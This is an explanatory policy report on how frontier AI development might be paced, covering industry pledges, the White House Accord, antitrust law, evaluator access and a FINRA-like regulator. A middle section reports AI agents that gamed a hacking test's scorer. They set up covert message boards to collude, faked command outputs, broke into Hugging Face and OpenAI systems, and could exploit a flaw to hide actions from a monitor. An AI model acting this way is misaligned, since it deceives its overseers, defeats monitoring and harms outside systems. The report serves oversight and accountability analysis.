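Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Rival companies' leaders responded within days, mostly in brief public remarks. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* gives OpenAI's and xAI's replies, and Alberto's AI newsletter *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports Google DeepMind's. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) gives Meta's position.

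| Company | Its leader's reply | What it committed to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" | Embedded evaluators |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis expressed support | Nothing specific |
| xAI | Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but thought research itself unlikely to slow | Nothing specific; he said companies could withhold new capabilities from the public |
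| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together | Nothing jointly; he pointed to Meta's own delay of a Muse model |

Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. OpenAI accepted inspection, which makes a breach easier to discover. But no company agreed to a maximum training run, a minimum delay or a penalty, so inspectors still had no joint limit to check OpenAI against. According to Zvi, the companies have admitted evaluators but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

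Still, Altman's quick reply is evidence for what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practice puts pressure on the others. In his second essay, Amodei says that when a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This lets technologists put a little pressure on companies without any formal body, though the main evidence for it is Amodei's own account. Zvi adds that candidates may cite a practice partly to please Anthropic, which would lead its competitors to overestimate the practice's importance.

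Other critics distrust the proposal because of who made it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slowdown could preserve its position as well as reduce risk. Anthropic may have both motives, and even if Amodei is sincere, that would not settle whether a company should have this power.

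The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's argument that companies should set standards together while legislation is under way, because laws take time. By November he was asking for mandatory risk assessments, audits and limits on the pace of development, and warned against relying on large technology companies to regulate themselves.

### The White House Accord

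President Trump rejected a slowdown, as Alberto recounts, but on 29 September he met technology executives at the White House and signed an agreement on safety controls called the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The other signatories were Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

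The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes much of the one-page text. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not break into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
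3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the response.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. According to the text, it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments by assigning duties to named parts of each company and requiring outsiders to check their work. It applies during training as well as after release. But its terms only concern controls, so a company can meet all of them while building more powerful models as fast as it likes.

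The accord also cannot be enforced under its own terms. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* finds that it includes no penalties, supervising agency or government certification, although Trump called it "morally binding". The text does not name the auditors or specify what they must test. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and an auditor that wants to keep its client may hesitate to write a damaging report. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that this freedom is an advantage because companies can use specialists without waiting for the government to license them, and can adapt their controls as the technology changes.

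The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could enforce the Accord, because it can act against companies that deceive the public. The FTC might punish a developer that announced a safeguard and failed to provide it. This would work best against a specific false claim, such as that an auditor had examined a model when none had. It would be harder to prove that a company had broken a vague promise of "robust" controls. The threat of punishment might also encourage companies to promise less, or to withdraw a promise publicly before breaking it.

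In October, Trump's AI task force set up a working group on the Accord under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that Clayton was also considering mandatory incident reports and wanted to make sure the commitments led to action.

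Officials met the signatory companies again on 3 December and announced target dates (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing its controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. These steps are easier to check than anything in the 2023 commitments because they are specific actions, such as hiring an auditor, with agreed dates. In early December none of the dates had passed, so it was too soon to say whether the companies had kept their word. The task force's 120-day term is due to end in February 2027, shortly after the last of these dates.

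### When restraint may break antitrust law

A joint slowdown could also be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors almost automatically, including deals to fix prices or limit output. They judge many others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Companies that lose a private antitrust suit can owe three times the damage they caused.

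*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the US law firm Holland & Knight, warns that opponents could describe a pacing agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. The developers would reply that they were protecting the public, but a 1978 US Supreme Court ruling suggests that this defence could fail. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap work would be unsafe. The court rejected that argument, holding that the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

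The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Anthropic's decision to delay its own training run involves no agreement, so it carries little risk. Companies can usually defend sharing a newly discovered security flaw or developing a common test, provided they do not also exchange prices or launch plans. An agreement not to release any model before June is much riskier because it directly limits what customers can buy. A common test could also become risky if the companies agreed to withhold every model that failed it.

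Existing antitrust exemptions offer only partial protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh the benefits of certain joint research and standards work, and it can limit damages to actual losses if participants notify the authorities. Holland & Knight considers this protection incomplete for pacing and recommends involving the government, possibly through new legislation. Congress could exempt the companies, but the president's signature on the Accord does not do so by itself.

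Antitrust law also creates a difficulty for conditional promises. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes one leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Such promises can sustain restraint when developers face the same choice repeatedly. But if competitors exchange them, a court may see evidence of an agreement to limit output. The article calls the coordinated pause the sharpest form of the antitrust problem.

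An earlier Lawfare article argued that legal uncertainty alone can discourage cooperation, and proposed clearer rules and legal protection for safety work. Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on what companies may do together, and Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The uncertainty may also give an excuse to companies that do not want to slow down.

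US officials have shown little sign of welcoming a joint slowdown. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The FTC is also investigating several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that a slowdown would protect Anthropic and other established companies while imposing costs that newcomers could not afford. An antitrust exemption would have to meet this objection, for instance by allowing companies to coordinate only on a particular danger, for a limited time and under public supervision.

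### Developers outside the agreements

Even a lawful agreement would cover only the companies that joined. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting, but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists both among those who did not sign. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum and had made the 2023 commitments, so a developer that supports one voluntary scheme may not support the next.

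No Chinese developer signed either. Alberto reports that China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Each capable developer outside an agreement poses the same problem for the signatories as the lab that races in the restraint game. Amodei acknowledges this problem among American companies, saying in a passage that The American Conservative quotes that regulation is the most effective method because it also covers companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

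Open-weight models are even harder to cover, because their developers give up control over how other people use them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI systems while people are using them, and considers how they might serve industry self-regulation and government regulation. Fifteen already have a working commercial basis at a major provider. This suggests that companies often have tools available to control the models they host, but Ansari distinguishes between whether a tool exists and how strong a safeguard it is.

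The ratings hold only when the organisation running the model cooperates and its users have limited skill and resources. No mechanism in the study is adequate against a determined state that runs a model itself. Someone who has a model's weights can retrain it to remove built-in safeguards, such as refusals to help with dangerous requests. Controls outside the model can still work after that. For example, a cloud provider might identify its customers and cut one off, but not when people run the model on their own computers.

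The ratings are one researcher's judgments. A second rater checked seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreed on five, and differed by one step on a four-point scale on the other two. The dependence on a cooperative operator is less open to dispute, because the operator controls the machine.

Ansari's work also exposes a weakness in any pacing agreement that limits only training. A model can improve its answers by making many attempts at a problem or reasoning for longer. In one illustration, a capability that needs 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that does more computing while it answers. The second model would fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A company could therefore respect a cap on training and still offer more powerful systems, and an outsider could do the same with someone else's open-weight model.

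## How much leverage do AI researchers and outside evaluators have?

Any limit on frontier AI, including one that companies set for themselves, requires someone who can tell whether developers comply. The researchers who build the models and the outside evaluators whom developers invite to test them are best placed to do this. Neither group can order a developer to stop, but both can make it harder to continue.

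### Where researchers' leverage comes from

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and competitors will readily hire those who do. AI companies pay high salaries even outside engineering. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical American professor of economics, philosophy or political science.

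Researchers also know about failures that outsiders don't, so people pay attention when one resigns in protest. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading laboratories of "gaming with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that his warning reached lawmakers and others well outside the field. CNBC (2026) notes that Amodei called for a slower pace after researchers had left his company and voiced such concerns, though nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much they influenced him.

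A threat to resign works like the penalty in the earlier test for a binding rule. Suppose n researchers threaten to leave over a release, a fraction q of them would actually leave, and each departure costs the company c in delay and recruitment. If the company considers only money, the threat succeeds when n × q × c exceeds G, its gain from the release. For the €500 million release in the earlier example, if each departure costs €5 million and 30 percent of those who threaten to leave would do so, about 333 people would have to make the threat.

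Owning shares in their company discourages researchers from warning about it. They often receive much of their pay in shares they cannot sell for years, so a warning that damages the company also makes them poorer. Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped these terms after Vox, a news site, reported them.

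Confidentiality agreements restrict what researchers can tell the public. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, published a letter complaining that such agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues" (quoted in The Hill).

A company that can replace people quickly has a low c. Automation could reduce c further, and leading AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. If models did half of each researcher's work and a departure therefore cost half as much, the threat in the example would need 667 people. Most staff could lose leverage this way, but the few researchers who directed the models might gain it by becoming harder to replace.

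The effect of a resignation also depends on where the researcher goes next. A researcher who leaves a careful developer for a careless one may speed up the second as much as they slow down the first.

### Project Maven and the OpenAI revolt

In early 2018 Google employees learned that their company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 of them, roughly 5 percent of the workforce, signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract. Around a dozen resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and a week later Google published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

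The protest very probably contributed to that decision, because some managers had hoped that Maven would lead to more military work. But the contract was small, reportedly about $9 million at first, so Google gave up little immediate income. Google did not leave the project immediately, and the Pentagon continued it with other contractors. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles. By then it had become firmer with protesters. In April 2024 it fired 28 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and it kept the contract.

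A much larger share of staff revolted at OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's controlling non-profit dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors had left. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, reportedly played a key role in removing Altman but later supported his return, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

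This threat to quit easily met the condition. About nine in ten employees had signed it, and Microsoft's offer meant that they could leave without losing their careers. They also stood to lose money because Altman's dismissal endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Microsoft and other investors were also pressing the board, so the staff's threat was not the only reason Altman returned.

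The episode gives little reason to expect staff to restrain frontier AI. OpenAI's employees defeated the one body with a formal right to remove their chief executive, and they had a financial interest in doing so. Researchers who wanted to delay a profitable model would be acting against their financial interests, and another company would be unlikely to offer to hire them all.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

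On 28 July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They did not propose a limit, threaten to refuse work or ask any company to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories acknowledged that no single laboratory was in a position to drop out of the race.

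*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list showing that 1,134 people signed on the first day, 867 by name and 267 anonymously. Willison later gave the total as 1,324. In a post reproduced in Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, put it at 1,386 and guessed that this was about 8 to 10 percent of all employees at frontier laboratories. That would mean the laboratories employ roughly 14,000 to 17,000 people.

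Amodei, two of his co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among those who endorsed the letter. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies, as Zvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had already discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

Executives had either signed the letter or approved of it, which made it harder for a government to dismiss as the view of a few disgruntled engineers. For the same reason, the letter put little pressure on the executives themselves. Despite their support, nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories withheld their names, which suggests that many employees still saw a risk in calling for restraint.

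The letter's vocabulary caught on. In September Amodei and Altman both said the industry needed to "pace the frontier", although they had backed the idea in July, so they may not have needed persuading. The signatories got less of what they wanted from Washington. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the White House Accord, which came two months later, as a sign that government regulation was not coming for now.

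Researchers with enough leverage to pace the frontier on their own would have had less need to ask Washington for help.

### How outside evaluators get access

METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, can examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's usual terms. The evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement and may then receive an early version of the model, a version with fewer safeguards, or the model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem. They run their own tests, and OpenAI reviews their report for accuracy and confidentiality before they can publish it.

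The contract extracts that OpenAI published treat an unreleased model, its outputs and evaluators' findings based on it as confidential, and evaluators need written approval to disclose any of these. Under these terms, an evaluator that found a serious danger in an unreleased model would need OpenAI's permission to warn the public before its launch.

METR (2026) worked under similar terms when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone in response to OpenAI's review of the report. But it also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not rely on the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

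The White House had more direct control over the same family of models. Hashim writes that in the week METR published its report, several outlets said officials had told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. Altman told his staff that the government would approve access customer by customer during a preview period.

Evaluators often have little time as well. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects dates from published reports. METR had two weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and did most of its work on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5.

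If a developer refuses access, evaluators can say so publicly, test the model after its release or take the matter to journalists and lawmakers.

### Who pays the evaluators

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, sometimes with free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline the offer. METR relies mainly on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, nor does it take donations from employees of frontier developers. It uses "significant free tokens" from the companies, which let it run their models without charge.

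METR has grown quickly. In August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, according to CNBC. Its total contributions in 2024 were $13.6 million, though the figures are not directly comparable because donors may pay a commitment over several years. METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said that it was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* explains that METR has to compete directly with the laboratories for staff. The shortage of researchers that gives them leverage over their employers therefore also makes it hard for evaluators to hire.

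Evaluators can depend on developers for more than payment. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) also warn about assessors who own shares in a developer or hope for a job there. They compare the risk to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that ignored signs of fraud at Enron while auditing it and earning millions from it in consulting fees. METR's funding rules deal with payment, but METR still needs developers to invite it back.

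### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers into its San Francisco offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names them as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. METR took no payment for the work. The researchers published their 91-page report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's shorter report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

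OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity, including their raw chains of thought. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what the investigators found. OpenAI had been running agents in separate environments on a hacking test called ExploitGym. On 8 July, one agent concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately and set up a message board that other agents could reach. Within four hours, agents had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test.

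They then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate because they wrongly believed the automatic scorer would otherwise fail them. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer worked. Agents faked the output of their own commands in more than 7 percent of the transcripts, although all the fakes the team saw were easy to notice. About 1,200 agents used the board, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason in their chains of thought was to find out how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

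Nobody could have learned these reasons from Hugging Face's damaged servers. The access therefore gave the team knowledge that mattered for preventing another attack, and the team was free to publish much of it. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

OpenAI still decided what the team could investigate. The agreement covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, mostly between 7 and 13 July. It left out the unauthorised message boards that agents had used during training since May, and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. The team could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its planned repairs. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure was probably more important for judging the incident's severity, according to The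 Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

The researchers also had little time. OpenAI first invited them for two days from 29 July, then asked them back twice, for six days in all. They could read the logs only in its offices. Cotra told The Indian Express that it took them until their last day there to understand the complex way the agents had organised themselves.

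There was so much text that the team relied on AI to analyze it, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had carried out about 5 percent of the attack. Wijk called the model's analysis "very credulous" because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. The team also could not run experiments on the unreleased model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers too.

Some readers refused to call the investigation independent. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one pointed out that OpenAI could end the arrangement or not invite the team back, and that it provided the computing, which METR valued at about $400,000. That criticism applies more to the investigation's scope than to its findings. Nothing in the report suggests that OpenAI made METR soften a conclusion, but OpenAI had no need to do so on subjects it had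 already excluded.

### The embedded-evaluator pledges

Before Amodei and Altman promised in September to give embedded evaluators access close to an employee's, OpenAI held a small trial. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The researchers saw internal code and documents, used OpenAI's devices and were escorted on site, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

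The evaluators had deeper access than in an ordinary test, but they could tell the public less. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI told them it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

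Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards and its models' behaviour. Anthropic said it would pay for the work because it was urgent, but thought that pooled or government money should fund evaluation in the long term. In October it was still discussing pilots with METR and other non-profits, which planned to use their own funds, CNBC reports.

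On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators for a first phase of embedded work. Zvi sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently |
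| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed; the two sides have yet to agree the scope of a second one |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing what happens inside the models | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

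Apollo has the strongest published terms on disclosure. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, long enough to follow up on early findings.

Outside evaluators still have less access than employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can often approve the members of an evaluator's team and choose which staff they meet. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Zvi adds that the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal messages, and that none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

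OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, which does not specify employee-like access. The agreements may well satisfy the Accord but fall short of what Altman had pledged. OpenAI calls this arrangement a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, so the gap could still narrow. In early December, the terms were public, but no results from the new assessments were.

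### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Embedded evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three people, whom the press identified as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation.

Two of them say OpenAI objected to their contact with evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him "because of the way I communicated with METR", but gave him no details and nothing in writing (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much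 to outside safety organisations. He took this as an implied accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI says an investigation found the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders described a breach of trust that went beyond the researchers' own account. They denied firing them over safety warnings or for speaking out. They did not say what the breach was, saying the company generally keeps employment matters private.

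The public evidence does not settle the dispute. OpenAI may have had a serious reason that it could not properly disclose, and the researchers may have had no way to know which conversation had broken the rules. Both accounts could be partly true if somebody gave an evaluator information that was useful for safety but protected by company policy. In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside organisations and to keep its promise to embed evaluators. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

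Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make evaluators' work harder. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones, according to CNBC. Evaluators can ask only about what they know exists, and they will often learn of it from an employee who chooses to mention it. Employees who fear for their jobs may answer the questions they are asked but volunteer nothing else.

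### Publicity and the right to stop a release

The table judges both groups on the six conditions, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Condition | Researchers | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Companies where enough staff object | Developers that invite them |
| Access to information | Often very good, but limited by team and by what they may pass on | Whatever the contract allows |
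| Power to stop | They can refuse to work, which may delay a project until managers replace them | None |
| Sanctions | Resignation and public criticism | An unfavourable report, where the contract permits it, or a public refusal to take part |
| Independence | Weak, because the developer provides their pay and shares | Mixed: METR refuses company money but needs access, while Anthropic pays Faculty |
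| Legitimacy | First-hand knowledge, but no public mandate and sometimes a financial interest | Expertise and published methods, but no public mandate |

Neither group has a right to stop a release. Their power depends mainly on what customers, investors, lawmakers and other researchers do once they hear a warning.

There is a good case that outside evaluators have enough leverage to change what developers do. A developer that wants banks and governments as customers could lose more from a credible report of hidden dangers than it would gain by launching a month earlier. Evaluators can also change a developer's conduct just by being right. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss open-weight models, outside reviewers criticised its method for estimating the worst that people could do with them, and OpenAI changed its tests. METR had earlier drafted an approach in which developers strengthen their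 safeguards as their models become more capable, and many companies adopted policies based on it.

Evaluators may also learn more if they have no veto, because a developer has less to fear from showing an unfinished model to someone who can only comment on it. METR values being able to try out evaluation methods without the friction of formal oversight.

Uncertain test results are another reason for caution about giving evaluators a veto. METR estimated the length of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust. An evaluator with a legal duty to approve or block the model would have had to defend its decision with evidence like this. Alex Mallen,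 a researcher at Redwood, told NPR that it is hard to ensure that results apply much beyond the specific settings of a test.

But publicity works only if the warning gets out in time, and the developer partly controls whether it does. A developer can reduce p, the chance that it is penalized for its conduct, by narrowing the scope of an evaluation, withholding permission to publish or making its staff afraid to talk. It has the most reason to do this when the findings would be most damaging. Customers also cannot punish a developer over an internal-only model they have never heard of.

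Disclosure terms like Apollo's raise p because the public can react to a refusal if an evaluator is able to report it. But the published descriptions of the November agreements don't mention any promise by OpenAI to hold a model back until an evaluator approves it.

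## Would an industry self-regulator modelled on FINRA have authority?

An outside evaluator can find that a model is dangerous, but somebody else has to decide whether the developer may release it. In 2026 several AI executives proposed that a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) make this decision. An SRO is a private body that an industry runs and pays for. The law makes its rules binding, and a public agency supervises it. The executives' example was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US brokerage firms.

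### How FINRA works

Suppose a brokerage firm sells bonds to pensioners and hides the risks. FINRA's examiners can demand the firm's records and question its staff. If the firm broke the rules, FINRA can fine it, order it to compensate the customers, suspend it or expel it. FINRA can also bar individual brokers from the industry for life. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the public agency that supervises FINRA, and finally to a federal court.

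According to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion. FINRA writes most of the detailed rules. Minor rule changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes need public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months.

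Most of these powers rest on the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which Congress has amended several times.

| Feature | What the statute provides | What FINRA's own rules add |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Firms that trade securities for the public must join, with few exceptions | Conditions for admission |
| Rule-making | The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can change them | The text of most rules |
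| Funding | Fees must be reasonable and fairly shared | The amount each firm pays |
| Examinations | FINRA must enforce the law and its own rules against members | What members must hand over, and when |
| Penalties | FINRA must be able to fine, suspend, expel and bar | How severe a penalty each breach deserves |
| Appeals | Review by the SEC, then by a federal court | A first appeal inside FINRA |
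| Board | Members must have fair representation, and the public a seat | A majority from outside the industry, under rules the SEC approves |

FINRA's penalties are effective because membership is compulsory. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that FINRA could not sue to collect its fines, but a broker who refuses to pay can still lose the right to work in the industry, which is usually worse than paying. For a firm, the value of membership (V in the earlier notation) is close to the value of its whole business.

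Congress at first left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves under the 1934 act, as Frazier (2026) recounts in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" but hoped never to use it. In 1938 the Maloney Act extended this approach to trading outside the exchanges, and the industry set up FINRA's predecessor under that act. Self-regulation left gaps, so in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to review penalties, change private rules and enforce the law directly.

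### From the G7 summit to a private plan

AI executives proposed a standards body to world leaders on 17 June 2026 at the G7 summit in Evian, France, five days after a US order forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked for a US-led body that would work closely with other democracies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged governments not to "splinter" into different rules. OpenAI's Sam Altman told them, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

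On 14 July, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a "Standards Body" modelled on FINRA, with federal oversight and funding mostly from the industry. The body would set a threshold on a group of benchmarks, and any model scoring above it would count as frontier. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover dangerous abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, and signs that a model deceives people or evades its safeguards. Once the process had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

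Hassabis wrote that the board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that he wanted a majority of independent members and hoped the body would be operating "before year-end". His framework did not say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory, or what law would require them.

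The plan also focuses on the last month before a release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so a pre-release review would probably have come too late to prevent the attack. Hassabis suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough, but he gave no procedure for ordering one.

TechCentral, a South African news site, reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Altman supported the proposal, while Elon Musk called it "a good starting point for discussions". Three days after Hassabis published it, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan (*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, carried by Claims Journal, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop the plan, which called for an independent AI regulator reporting to the SEC. Officials had not settled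 how to fund the regulator, how it would assess models or what the SEC would do. The SEC's usual work is protecting investors, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet sold shares to the public.

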